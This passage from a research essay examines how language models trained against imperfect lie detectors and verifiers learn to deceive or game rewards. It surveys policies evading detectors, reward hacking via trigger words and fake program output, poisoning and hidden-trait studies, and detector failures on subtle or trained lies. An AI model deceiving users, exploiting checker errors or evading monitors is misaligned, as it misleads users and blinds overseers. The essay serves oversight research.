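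The size of this difference is uncertain because Cundy and Gleave are inconsistent about the standard reward model. In the main text, they write that its policies lie in the overwhelming majority of cases when sensitivity is below about 70%, and elsewhere that the deception rate exceeds 85% when sensitivity is below about 75%. They put the change to honesty at 60% only in the appendix that compares the two reward models. If the true figure is closer to 75%, the categorical model made little difference to the sensitivity at which policies turn honest. They report that the categorical model generally led to more deception at a given sensitivity, so the direction of the effect is better supported than its size.

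Even a small effect would warrant caution, because reward models are likely to improve. Cundy and Gleave expect larger models to need fewer examples, which would let them learn to evade the detector at higher sensitivities than in these experiments. They also doubt that a strong KL penalty is practical for the most capable systems, since developers of reasoning models have been using lower and lower values of β.

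The follow-up is somewhat reassuring because undetected deception fell with size at t = 99%. It should have risen if larger reward models had learned the exception and the policies had exploited it. But the KL target of 0.15 kept those policies from drifting far. Hollinsworth and colleagues acknowledge that this target may be lower than in very aggressive training runs, although it is twice the 0.075 reported for the final run of Olmo 3, an openly published language model. They did only one run at each sensitivity for the 405B model, and did not test whether it would stay honest under a much weaker penalty.

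Reward models' difficulty in learning rare patterns helps here, but researchers are trying to fix it. *PAFO* (2026) found that reward models that adapt to individual users are less accurate for people with uncommon preferences, and proposes training specialised reward models on minority groups so that the majority's preferences do not dominate. That method requires knowing which group each example belongs to, and a developer does not know which unflagged responses are missed lies. But a technique that helped reward models learn rare patterns without such labels could also help them learn which lies the detector misses.

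## Does the share of wrong labels predict what a model learns?

Two of the lie-detector results count against the disagreement share as a predictor. Under expert review at t = 57%, about 21% of responses had the wrong label, and the policy lied in 93% of its answers. With the MASK-trained detector under automatic rejection, about 25% of responses had the wrong label, and undetected deception stayed about as low as under expert review. The comparison is rough because the two policies come from different papers with different training recipes.

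Better evidence comes from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which an automatic checker scores each of the model's responses. The checker might compare an arithmetic answer with an answer key, or run a program against tests. Real checkers make mistakes, and several research groups have added mistakes on purpose to see what a model learns.

In this literature, a "positive" is an answer the checker accepts, whereas in lie detection it is a response the detector flags as a lie. A checker's false positive is therefore a wrong answer that the checker accepts, which corresponds to a missed lie. The terms "false acceptance" and "false rejection" avoid this ambiguity. A false acceptance rate a corresponds to 1 − t, and a false rejection rate b corresponds to q. Youden's J is the same either way, since (1 − b) − a = (1 − q) − (1 − t) = t − q.

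### Why random errors scale the learning signal

Suppose a checker gives 1 point to an answer it accepts and 0 to one it rejects, and suppose its errors are random, meaning that they depend only on whether the answer is right. Right answers then earn 1 − b on average and wrong answers earn a. The difference is

(1 − b) − a = J.

With a perfect checker, the difference in average reward between right and wrong answers, J, is 1. GRPO subtracts the group's average from each reward, so only this difference affects what the policy learns. A checker with a = 20% and b = 10% gives 70% of the full signal and still favors right answers. At J = 0, right and wrong answers receive the same average reward, and below zero, wrong answers receive more.

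GRPO also divides by the spread of rewards in the group. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out the effect. If a share w of the policy's answers is wrong, the average reward is m = (1 − b) − J·w, and right answers lead wrong ones by

J / √(m(1 − m))

after the division. The square root is positive, so J alone determines the sign. In their model, w changes over time at the rate

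−η · J / √(m(1 − m)) · [w(1 − w)]²,

where η is the learning rate. The share of wrong answers shrinks towards zero if J is positive, stays put if J is zero and grows towards one if J is negative. Random errors then change how fast the policy learns without changing where it ends up. At J = 0.5, the policy needs roughly twice as many steps to get to the same place.

When right and wrong answers are equally common, the disagreement share is D = (1 − J)/2, so J and D can each be calculated from the other. When one kind of answer is much more common, J alone doesn't determine D, because D, unlike J, depends on the base rate.

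### A test on programming problems

Rad and colleagues tested the prediction by training a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 10,000 Python problems. They flipped the test results at random with chosen probabilities, ran each setting five times and used the true tests to measure accuracy on 594 other problems. Before this training, the model solved 12.8% of those problems. The fourth column below is calculated from that figure and the error rates.

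| J | False acceptances | False rejections | Wrong rewards at the start | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 19% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 9% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 61% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 59% | 0.2% |

Accuracy follows J throughout the table, but not the share of wrong rewards. The model improved with 61% of its rewards wrong but lost nearly all its ability with 59% wrong, and it learned less with 9% wrong than with 19%.

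The two settings at J = 0.3 differ by 1.4 points, and the one with false acceptances did worse. Rad and colleagues relate this to how fast errors disappear late in training, but their own formulas predict faster late progress for that setting, which has no false rejections. The start of training offers a better explanation. When 87% of answers are wrong, a checker that makes only false rejections gives very few rewards, so the spread of rewards is small and each one has a larger effect. According to the formula, the signal is then 2.3 times as strong as with false acceptances. In the groups of eight responses they used, the advantage shrinks to about a quarter, because most groups contain no reward at all.

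By the same calculation, the order reverses when most answers are right, and random wrong flags would slow learning more than random missed lies at the same J.

The experiment had no KL penalty and stopped after 1,410 steps, so it could not show whether the noisier runs would eventually catch up. The theory predicts that they would not catch up with a penalty, because the policy settles between the reference model and perfect accuracy, and a smaller J leaves it closer to the reference. The lie-detector experiments all used a KL penalty, so even random errors could have made those policies permanently less honest.

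A positive J is also not enough under the reward rule in DolusChat, because a missed lie there earns 2 and a truth only 1. Under automatic rejection, truths earn 1 − 2q on average and lies earn 2 − 3t, which gives truths a lead of

3t − 2q − 1.

A detector with t = 30% and q = 0 has a J of 0.3, but the lead is −0.1, so training favours lying.

### The same error rate in different arrangements

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, kept the error rate fixed and changed which errors occurred together. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on 374 short Python problems with three tests each and evaluated it on 90 others. Depending on the arrangement, they flipped individual test results, all three results for a program, one test's result for every program in a group, or every result in a group. False acceptances and false rejections were equally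 likely, and they drew new errors each time a problem came up, so the checker's mistakes did not persist.

Flipping whole groups did little damage at error rates up to 30%. With correct tests, the average reward late in training was 0.890. It stayed within 1 percentage point of that at error rates up to 20%, and was 1.4 points lower at 25% and 2.0 points lower at 30%. It fell substantially at error rates of 40% and above. These estimates are imprecise because each setting had only three to six runs. At 20%, the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

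The algebra explains the tolerance. Flipping a whole group turns each response's score relative to the average, A, into −A. If this happens with probability p, the average signal is

(1 − p)A − pA = (1 − 2p)A,

and 1 − 2p is J when both error rates equal p. At 30%, the policy still gets 40% of the signal, and the ranking within each group is either entirely right or entirely reversed.

At an error rate of 10%, the best reward during training was 0.891 when whole groups were flipped and 0.893 when one test was flipped across the group, compared with 0.900 for correct tests. It was lower when errors affected programs separately, at 0.864 for whole programs and 0.854 for single test results. All four arrangements give a program the same expected reward, but separate errors disrupt the ranking within a group. Although most of these settings had only two runs, the lower figures are more relevant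 to a lie detector because it scores one response at a time.

Plesner and colleagues also replaced the tests with language models that predicted whether each program would pass. The best reward was 0.871 when training with a 30-billion-parameter judge and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter judge. With the smaller judge, reward then fell while the judge's scores kept rising. Both judges accepted more than 90% of correct results, but a larger share of the smaller judge's acceptances were wrong. The experiment had one run per judge, so it cannot isolate the cause, but this pattern would be expected if the policy had learned what the judge wrongly accepts.

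### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

The policy trained at t = 57% lied even though the average lie earned less than the truth. Random errors cannot explain this, so the detector's errors must have had something in common that the policy could learn.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues studied such errors under controlled conditions in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026). They call an error systematic if it depends on the question or the response, for example on a keyword or the format of the answer. A policy can learn to trigger or avoid a systematic error, so the checker's error rates can change during training even though the checker does not. The rates stay constant when errors are random.

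The task was adding and subtracting decimal numbers, which both models did correctly about a fifth of the time at the start. Each row of the table describes one fault the researchers built into an otherwise perfect checker, and the other columns give the trained models' accuracy on new problems.

| Fault in the checker | Qwen3, 1.7B | OLMo3, 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
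| Rejects half of right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers in one common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts wrong answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing a polite opening word | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing a word associated with code | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Random errors lowered scores by a few points, or by up to 13.5 for OLMo. False acceptances lowered Qwen's scores more than false rejections did, but the reverse was true for OLMo, so the ordering that Rad and colleagues found is not general. Systematic false acceptances lowered scores far more than random errors did, and the size of the drop varied enormously with the word that triggered them.

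The model could use the polite word and still do the arithmetic. It put the word at the start of an otherwise normal solution, received the reward whether or not the answer was right, and stopped improving. To use the other word, the model wrote something that looked like a program, followed by a made-up result, so training rewarded it for not doing the calculation. The same pattern appeared in repeat runs and in a model with 32 billion parameters.

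Egashira and colleagues define a trigger's conditional advantage to predict which errors cause a collapse. It measures how far above or below their group's average the responses containing the trigger would score with a perfect checker. They trained 51 models, each with a different three-word phrase as the trigger. Phrases that were common at the start led to collapse if they appeared with wrong answers and to a plateau if they appeared with right ones. Rarer phrases that appeared with wrong answers tended to disappear before the policy could exploit them.

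The error rate before training doesn't show any of this. In one comparison, one version of the checker accepted wrong answers slightly above or below the right one, while the other accepted them on only one side. The one-sided version accepted fewer wrong answers at the start but led to worse results, apparently because it pushed the model to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

How reliably the trigger works also matters. When the code-related word fooled the checker only 80% of the time, training slowed a lot but did not fully collapse. At 50%, the model did not exploit the word at all, and its accuracy rose almost as quickly as with a perfect checker. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a synthesis of 58 studies, attributes this to a low conditional advantage. But that quantity is calculated with a perfect checker, so it does not depend on how often the trigger works.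 A simpler explanation is that once the model gets more than half of its sums right, solving them earns more reward than using a trigger that works half the time. This is also incomplete, because the trigger would have earned more reward at the start.

For DolusChat the corresponding break-even point is two thirds, meaning that a style of lie must escape the detector more often than that to earn a higher average reward than the truth. A detector that catches each recognisable style half the time would leave no style above that point, but one with the same overall sensitivity that always catches some styles and always misses others would give the missed styles a reward of 2 every time.

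Systematic false rejections were much less harmful. In an extreme test, the checker rejected every answer written in English, which at first meant nearly all the correct answers. Qwen switched to Chinese and then learned the arithmetic, though later than usual. This fits the finding that wrong flags did little damage in the lie-detector experiments, since a policy can often find another way to tell the truth. Egashira and colleagues add that if a checker rejects every answer in some domain, the policy has nothing to learn from in that domain.

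### Do checkers in use behave the same way?

Some wrong labels can strongly affect what a model learns. Gupta and Joshi describe a run in which a language-model judge tended to accept responses with a stock opening, and 94% of the policy's outputs eventually consisted of that opening. With another judge, five of ten runs on mathematics problems collapsed, mostly into empty answers that the judge accepted.

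Other faults in real checkers are harmless. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examined a published set of programming tests that accepts some wrong programs. Gupta and Joshi report that the faulty tests raised the training reward by about 8 points but left accuracy on new problems unchanged, and that false acceptances did not increase over 800 steps. The errors were systematic, but they were specific to particular problems, and the policy did not learn a general way to exploit them. A lie detector that missed only lies about certain facts might likewise do less harm than one that missed lies told in a certain tone.

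Gupta and Joshi conclude from the 58 studies that the damage depends less on how often a checker makes mistakes than on whether the policy can find and reproduce them. The evidence is narrow, since 44 of the 46 studies that trained a policy used a Qwen model.

Youden's J does not always predict what a model learns, even when the errors are random. The synthesis covers experiments by Lv and colleagues in which a Qwen model scored 72% on a mathematics benchmark after training with the rewards flipped on 40% of questions, compared with 76% when trained on clean rewards. A Llama model collapsed when 30% were flipped, although J was still 0.4. Random rewards, which have a J of zero, raised another Qwen model's score by 21 points. Researchers disagree about why. One explanation is that the benchmark was already in the model's training data, in which case the model was not learning from the rewards.

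### Number or share?

A policy can exploit a systematic error only if its training data, or the reward model's, contains enough examples of the error. The disagreement share doesn't measure how many there are. At t = 99%, a dataset with 60,000 lies contains 600 missed ones, while a dataset with 6 million lies contains 60,000. The sensitivity, D and the skew are the same in both, but the larger dataset has more than three times as many missed lies as DolusChat at t = 70%, where GRPO policies mostly lied.

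In the main lie-detector experiments, the dataset stayed the same size as sensitivity rose, so the number of missed lies and their share fell together. Research on data poisoning, the planting of bad examples in training data, has separated the number of bad examples from their share.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They planted documents in the training text to teach models to produce gibberish after a particular phrase. At every model size, 250 planted documents were enough, but 100 were not. The largest models saw more than 20 times as much ordinary text as the smallest, so the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of their training text, compared with 0.0035% for the smallest. Fine-tuning existing models showed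 the same pattern. Raising the number of ordinary examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference, and the number of bad examples mattered most.

The figure of 250 is not an estimate of how many missed lies a reward model needs. Each planted document contained an unmistakable phrase that ordinary text lacks, so no ordinary example contradicted what the model learned from that phrase. Missed lies may share only a vague tone, and some caught lies have that tone as well. Souly and colleagues also studied only a few simple behaviours, and say that complex ones may need more examples.

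More good data can even strengthen the effect of bad data. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on 5,000 examples designed to pass on a hidden trait, all with the same name in the prompt. The model did not pick up the trait. When they mixed in 100,000 ordinary examples of the same task without the name, the share of bad examples fell from 100% to about 5%, but the model showed the trait in 72% of its answers to prompts containing the name, and never without it. Training for as many steps on the bad examples alone had no such effect.

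The ordinary examples seem to help by showing the same task without the trait. With only bad examples, the model could link the trait to either the task or the name. Unrelated data did not help in this experiment, and the effect disappeared when the researchers removed the names. With 100,000 ordinary examples, the model needed at least about 500 bad ones for the effect to appear.

Clarke and colleagues offer a simple regression model of the process, in which the strength of the learned trait is

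L = 1 / (1 + c/n_bad + c/(a + s·n_clean)).

Here n_bad and n_clean are the numbers of bad and clean examples, s is the similarity of the two tasks on a scale from 0 to 1, and a and c are constants for how strongly training resists each explanation. As n_clean grows, the last term approaches zero and L approaches 1/(1 + c/n_bad), an upper limit that depends only on the number of bad examples.

Caught lies could provide this kind of contrast. They answer the same prompts as the missed lies but lack whatever let those past the detector, and they receive the opposite reward. With the constants that Clarke and colleagues chose for illustration (a = 50, c = 1,500) and s = 1, 600 missed lies among 60,000 give an L of 0.28, and 60,000 among 6 million give 0.98. Nobody has fitted the formula to lie-detector data, so these figures support only the conclusion that, at the same sensitivity, a model learns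 the exception better from a larger dataset.

The share still matters. When missed lies make up a smaller share of all lies, a feature has to be more distinctive of them before a reward model scores a lie above the truth. More data does not lower that requirement, but it makes such a feature easier to find. Clarke and colleagues also saw the effect weaken once bad examples became so rare that a training batch contained fewer than one on average. In a dataset of fixed size, the effect was strongest with 30% bad examples.

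If what a model learns depends on the number of missed lies rather than their share, a sensitivity that works on a small dataset may fail on a large one. To miss only 600 of 6 million lies, a detector would need a sensitivity of 99.99%. In the bell-curve model of Cundy and Gleave's detector, that means flagging about 60% of truthful responses.

### From checkers to preference data

The result for random errors carries over well to preference labels. If each label has a probability ε of being swapped, the average signal shrinks by a factor of 1 − 2ε, just as it does with a checker whose two error rates both equal ε. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a version of DPO that divides by this factor to undo the shrinkage. The division is impossible at ε = 50%, where the labels contain no information. Reward models also degrade gradually in practice. *Beyond Binary Preferences*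 (2026) reports results for an 8-billion-parameter reward model trained with different shares of its labels randomised. Its accuracy on a standard benchmark was 80% with a quarter of the labels random, 76% with half random, and 53%, close to chance, with all of them random.

However, errors in preference data are usually not random. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) notes that labellers disagree more on complex or ambiguous prompts, and *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) models errors that depend on features such as the length of a response. In *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026) compared the two kinds of error in simulated robots that learn to move from pairwise preferences, using a training method designed to filter out random errors. In some settings, errors that depended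 on features of the movement hurt the method much more than random errors at the same rate, but in others the random errors were harder to handle.

Preference training should limit exploitation more than RLVR does. In RLVR, a faulty checker scores the policy's responses throughout training, so the policy can find a loophole that nobody knew about. In preference training, a lie detector's errors affect the policy only if the reward model has learned them from a fixed dataset or generalised from them. If it has, the reward model acts like a faulty checker, scoring every response the policy writes.

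The reward model can also turn random errors in the labels into systematic errors in its scores. If lies in a certain style escape the detector half the time, a reward model that can't tell which ones will escape gives them all roughly the same intermediate score. It can memorise individual errors as well, and *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling* warns that policy training then amplifies them.

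Poisoning studies do little to show whether the number or the share of bad examples matters in preference data. Clarke and colleagues cite a 2023 RLHF experiment by Rando and Tramèr, in which bad examples did not implant a general hidden behaviour when they made up less than about 5% of the preference data. In DolusChat, missed lies appear in 5% of pairs at t = 95%. But as Souly and colleagues point out, earlier poisoning studies like this one did not vary the mixture of clean and bad data, so the 5% could reflect either a minimum share or a minimum number in a dataset of that size.

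## How can missed lies be counted when only flagged responses are checked?

Experts who review only flagged responses see the caught lies and the wrong flags. The missed lies go to the cheap labeller, who does not recognise them. From these reviews, a developer can therefore count the truths the detector wrongly flagged but not the lies it missed.

Suppose experts review the flagged responses from a set of 120,000 and find 1,080 lies and 1,188 truths. If 1% of all responses are lies, the detector caught 1,080 of 1,200, so its sensitivity is 90% and it missed 120. If 2% are lies, it caught 1,080 of 2,400, so its sensitivity is 45% and it missed 1,320. The experts' findings are the same in both cases, and the false-positive rate is about 1% in both because the number of truthful responses barely changes. If flagged responses are rejected automatically, without expert review, the developer knows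 only that there were 2,268 flags.

Cundy and Gleave could measure the lie detector's sensitivity on the whole preference dataset, including all the lies it missed, because DolusChat records which responses are lies. A developer labelling new data has no such record, which is why they need a detector.

### Verification bias

Medical researchers have the same difficulty with screening tests. Men with a high result on a blood test for prostate cancer may have a biopsy, but men with a low result usually do not. If researchers calculate the test's sensitivity only from men who had a biopsy, they leave out most of the cancers the test missed and overestimate its sensitivity. Statisticians call this verification bias.

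Checking a few unflagged responses does not remove the bias by itself. In the example with 120 missed lies, suppose experts also check a random 5% of the unflagged responses, about 5,900, and find six lies. Pooling all the checked responses gives a sensitivity of 1,080 out of 1,086, or 99.4%, and a false-positive rate of 1,188 out of about 7,070, or 17%. The true figures are 90% and 1%. The pooled figures are wrong because experts checked every flagged response but only one in 20 of the others.

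Counting each randomly checked response 20 times corrects both rates, because each one represents 20 unflagged responses. The six lies then count as 120. Colin Begg and Robert Greenes published a correction of this kind for diagnostic tests in 1983. It works only if the choice of which unflagged responses to check is unrelated to whether they are lies. Checking responses that users complained about would break this condition, because people complain about the lies they notice.

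Fraud detection works similarly. A bank's investigators examine the transactions its detector flags and normally treat the rest as legitimate. But customers also report payments they don't recognise on their statements, so the bank eventually learns of many frauds its detector missed. Someone deceived by a language model may never find out. For example, the finance chief in DolusChat who is told that nothing unusual has happened has no statement to check the answer against.

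Treating unchecked responses as honest can also damage the next detector. If the developer trains it on the experts' verdicts and labels every passed response truthful, the missed lies become training examples of honesty. The new detector then learns to pass the same kinds of lies, and its errors match the labels in the data and so appear correct.

### Estimating lies from the number of flags

If the detector's error rates are already known, the number of flags is enough to estimate the number of lies. The share of responses that the detector flags, a, consists of caught lies and wrong flags:

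a = t·f + q·(1−f).

Solving for the base rate gives

f = (a − q) / (t − q).

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it in the same way for language models that grade other models' answers, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it for reporting the results of such grading. Multiplying the estimated base rate by 1 − t gives the share of responses that are missed lies.

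In the example, the detector flags 2,268 of 120,000 responses, so a = 1.89%. If t = 90% and q = 1%, the formula gives a base rate of 1%. If t is 45% instead, it gives 2%. The correction therefore still depends on a sensitivity measured on other data, and the count will be wrong if that sensitivity is wrong.

When lies are rare, the estimate depends even more on the false-positive rate. Cundy and Gleave's validation set has only 325 truths, so a measured q of 1% could mean a true rate as low as 0.2% or as high as 2.7%. With 1.89% of responses flagged, a q of 0.2% would imply that 1.9% of responses are lies, while a q of 2.7% would make the estimate negative. *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024), a paper on medical testing, notes that the estimate is negative whenever the share of positive results is below the false-positive rate.

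Confidence intervals can also be misleading at such low rates. *Estimating SARS-CoV-2 Seroprevalence* (2021) tested a version of the estimator on simulated antibody surveys in which 1% of people had been infected and the test was right 99% of the time for both infected and uninfected people. Intervals meant to contain the true figure 95% of the time did so in only 59% of a sample of 200.

The denominator, t − q, is Youden's J. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when J is small. The correction multiplies any error in the flag rate by 1/J, which is about 1.1 when J = 0.9 and 20 when J = 0.05.

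If a detector flags nothing, the correction has no data to use. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an automated judge of AI agents that handle transactions, which found only about a fifth of the kinds of fault present. The judge reported no faults in one set of conversations, and the paper concludes that a rate near zero from such a judge is little evidence of the true rate. It adds that any higher rate from an insensitive judge is a large undercount. That holds if the judge rarely flags good conversations, but a lie detector can also overcount, as in the example above, where it flagged 1.89% of responses when only 1% were lies.

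Careful use of the correction accounts for uncertainty in the error rates. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide whether pairs of peer-review comments were similar. On 164 pairs with known answers, GPT-5.4 recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. The researchers then applied it to 65,704 pairs and recalculated the result 10,000 times with randomly varied error rates, so the final interval reflects the small size of the test set. They acknowledge that the method assumes the error rates are the same across all the pairs.

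Another method avoids that assumption by having experts check a random sample of the data in question. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* gives a version called PPI++ (for prediction-powered inference), which in this setting is

f = (share of lies in the sample) + λ·(flag rate in all the data − flag rate in the sample).

Suppose that 1.2% of the experts' sample are lies, and that the detector flags 2.3% of the sample but 1.9% of the whole dataset. The sample probably contains a slightly higher share of lies than the dataset, so with λ = 0.5 the estimate falls by half the 0.4-point difference, from 1.2% to 1.0%. The constant λ sets how much the detector's flags adjust the estimate, and it is small for a poor detector. The estimate depends mostly on the experts' sample, so the number of lies in that sample limits its precision.

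### How many checks it takes

A detector with a sensitivity of 99% would miss about three of the 325 lies in Cundy and Gleave's validation set. With three misses, the 95% confidence interval for the sensitivity runs from about 97.3% to 99.8%. In a dataset of 60,000 lies, that range corresponds to between about 120 and 1,600 missed lies. Cundy and Gleave also used the 325 lies to choose the detector's threshold, so counting the misses among them would not test the threshold independently.

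If a detector caught all 325 lies, its miss rate could still be as high as 0.9%. This follows from the "rule of three", by which the 95% upper limit on the failure rate after no failures is roughly three divided by the number of trials.

Estimating a miss rate to within a fifth of its value requires about 100 misses. At a sensitivity of t = 99%, about 10,000 known lies are needed to get that many, and if only 1% of responses are lies, experts would have to read about a million responses to find them. The full preference dataset has 58,500 lies, so a sensitivity of 99% there would give 585 misses and an interval of 0.92% to 1.08% for the miss rate. Cundy and Gleave's reported sensitivities on that dataset are therefore much more precise than a developer's estimates are likely to be.

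A developer who wants to know how many lies got through can also sample the passed responses directly. With f = 1%, t = 90% and q = 1%, missed lies make up 0.1% of all responses, and passed truths make up 98%. About one passed response in 980 is then a lie. If experts check n of them at random, the chance of finding at least one lie is

1 − (1 − 1/980)^n,

which reaches 95% at about 2,900 checks. The table gives the same calculation for other cases, along with the number of checks needed to find about 15 lies, which is enough to estimate the total to within about half.

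| Base rate f | t | q | Lies among passed responses | Checks for a 95% chance of finding one | Checks to find about 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 1% | 1 in 11 | 32 | 160 |
| 50% | 99% | 10% | 1 in 91 | 270 | 1,400 |
| 10% | 90% | 1% | 1 in 90 | 270 | 1,400 |
| 10% | 99% | 10% | 1 in 810 | 2,400 | 12,000 |
| 1% | 90% | 1% | 1 in 980 | 2,900 | 15,000 |
| 1% | 99% | 10% | 1 in 8,900 | 26,700 | 134,000 |

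A better detector is harder to check because it leaves fewer missed lies to find. In the last row, a dataset of 120,000 responses would contain only 12 missed lies, so the experts could read every passed response and still not find 15. But if they check 2,900 random passed responses and find no lies, the developer can be 95% confident that at most about one passed response in 1,000 is a lie.

### Lies told without instruction

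All these calculations use a single sensitivity, as if the detector were equally good at catching every kind of lie. Overall sensitivity is an average:

t = w₁·t₁ + w₂·t₂ + …,

where each w is one kind of lie's share of all lies, and each t is the detector's sensitivity to that kind. A rare kind of lie has little effect on the average, even if the detector misses nearly all of it.

Hollinsworth and colleagues found that the detector missed most of the lies that Llama models told without an added instruction to deceive. These uninstructed lies made up 271 of the 2,979 lies in the test set for the 8B model and 122 of the 2,928 for the 70B model. At the threshold in use, the detector flagged only 9% of the uninstructed lies from the 8B model and 2% of those from the 70B model.

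The overall results hardly show this. If the 8B detector caught 99% of the instructed lies, its overall sensitivity would still be 91%. Its AUC on all the lies together was 0.94, compared with 0.98 for the 70B detector.

Uninstructed lies might occur on harder prompts, so the researchers also compared each lie with the truthful answer to the same prompt. For uninstructed lies, the lie scored higher in 61% of pairs for the 8B model and 72% for the 70B model, compared with 50% expected by chance. For detectors trained on the original DolusChat responses, the figures were 54% and 53%. For instructed lies, they ranged from 90% to 100%.

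Hollinsworth and colleagues consider the missed lies subtle, so they do not take the misses as strong evidence that the detector is broken. These lies mislead by omission, euphemism or selective framing, and several disclose the damaging fact almost as plainly as the truthful answer does. In one case, a refugee shelter has received only 60% of its promised food. The deceptive answer claims that the programme is meeting 82% of its commitments, then admits that the last delivery was 40% short. The deceptive answer scored 0.16 and the truthful one 0.20.

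If most of the missed lies are like this one, missing them does limited harm, and some may not be lies at all. But training against a detector can push a policy towards subtle lies. A human annotator read responses from an 8B policy trained at t = 70% and found that many of the lies played down the severity of a problem, changed the subject or left out the assistant's role in the problem.

The instructed lies may also be unusually easy to catch. When told to deceive, the 8B model sometimes wrote as if it were acting the part of a liar. One answer about an advertising campaign begins with a "nervous smile" and later has the assistant lean in and lower its voice. A detector could catch many such answers by recognising the acting. Hollinsworth and colleagues did not test this explanation.

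The blind spot matters most if a model's lies in ordinary use are uninstructed. If 1,200 of 120,000 responses are lies, a developer who trusts a sensitivity of 91% would expect the detector to miss about 110 of them, but at a sensitivity of 9% it would miss about 1,090.

It is unclear how common uninstructed lies were in the data as a whole. Based on the figures above, they made up 9% and 4% of the test lies, but Hollinsworth and colleagues report 27–29% when describing how they generated the data. If 28% of lies were uninstructed and the detector caught 9% of those, its overall sensitivity could not exceed about 75%.

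### Error rates on new data

Sensitivity and the false-positive rate can also change when the developer applies the detector to a different kind of text. At t = 90%, detectors trained on DolusChat flagged less than 3% of DolusChat truths for all models above 1 billion parameters. Detectors trained on MASK flagged over 30% of DolusChat truths for Qwen models.

A developer who used the old false-positive rate on the new data would greatly overestimate the number of lies. If 1% of the new responses are lies (f), and the detector flags 90% of lies (t) and 30% of honest responses (q), it flags 30.6% of all responses. With the old rate of q = 3%, the Rogan–Gladen formula would put the share of lies at 32% instead of 1%.

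Asking the model about its answer can make a detector transfer better. Hollinsworth and colleagues added a short exchange after each response, in which a user asks "Did you respond truthfully?" and the assistant says yes, and read the activations at that point. For Llama models, this greatly improved a detector trained on 612 simple true and false statements and slightly improved one trained on MASK, but for Qwen models it made detectors somewhat worse on all the datasets.

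A developer who did not know which new responses were lies would see the detector flagging more responses, but could not tell whether the model was lying more or the detector was making more mistakes.

In *Did you lie?*, the UK AI Security Institute found that sensitivity can fall just as sharply. The researchers first tested detectors on models prompted to lie about trivia. They then trained versions of two Qwen models to conceal something. One version believes that the user is a woman and translates "I went to the bakery" into French with feminine grammar, but denies knowing the user's gender when asked. The researchers kept only training examples in which the model's written reasoning showed the hidden belief, because a model that has only learned to repeat a false sentence may not be lying.

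The table gives median results for three of the detectors on the same two Qwen models. Balanced accuracy is the average of t and 1 − q, so Youden's J is twice the balanced accuracy minus 1.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | J, trained lies | AUC, prompted lies | AUC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activations during the answer | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.04 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
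| Activations when the model is asked if it lied | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.30 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Replies to unrelated yes/no questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

At a J of 0.04, the Rogan–Gladen correction multiplies every error in the flag rate by 25. At 0.00, it can't be used.

For the detector in the first row, balanced accuracy fell almost to chance, but the AUC stayed well above chance. The scores therefore still contained some information about lying, and part of the problem was the threshold, which the researchers set to flag 1% of answers to ordinary requests. In the bell-curve model, a detector with an AUC of 0.75 and a q of 1% catches only about 9% of lies.

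A language model that read the written reasoning did much better, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on the trained lies. The comparison favours this model because the researchers had selected for lies that show up in the reasoning. Beliefs that a model never writes down could be much harder to find.

*Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of whether more varied training data would help. The researchers, from MATS, a research training programme, and the Anthropic Fellows Program, collected about 200,000 labelled examples from 12 situations that tempt models to lie. They fine-tuned Google's Gemma 3 models to detect whether a transcript contained a lie, training on half the types of lie and testing on the rest. The AUC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types used in training but levelled off at 0.70–0.75 on new types, barely better than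 asking the model without fine-tuning.

Detectors seemed to transfer between types of lie that were similar on the surface. A detector trained on models that denied being able to draw pictures out of text characters also recognised models that deliberately played chess badly. In both cases, the model pretends to be unable to do something. Detectors trained on factual lies did not transfer to role-play. Larger models did well without any fine-tuning. Qwen3-235B reached an AUC of 0.98–0.99 when asked directly, but the test data was balanced, so these scores give little indication of how many wrong flags it would produce when lies are rare.

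Neither evaluation used DolusChat or trained a policy on the detector's labels, so the results don't show how often the detectors in the preference-learning experiments would fail elsewhere. They suggest that sensitivity measured on familiar lies is a poor predictor of sensitivity to unfamiliar ones. The 58,500 lies in the preference dataset make the sensitivity estimate precise for DolusChat, but they provide no information about kinds of lie that DolusChat doesn't contain.

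### Deciding what counts as a lie

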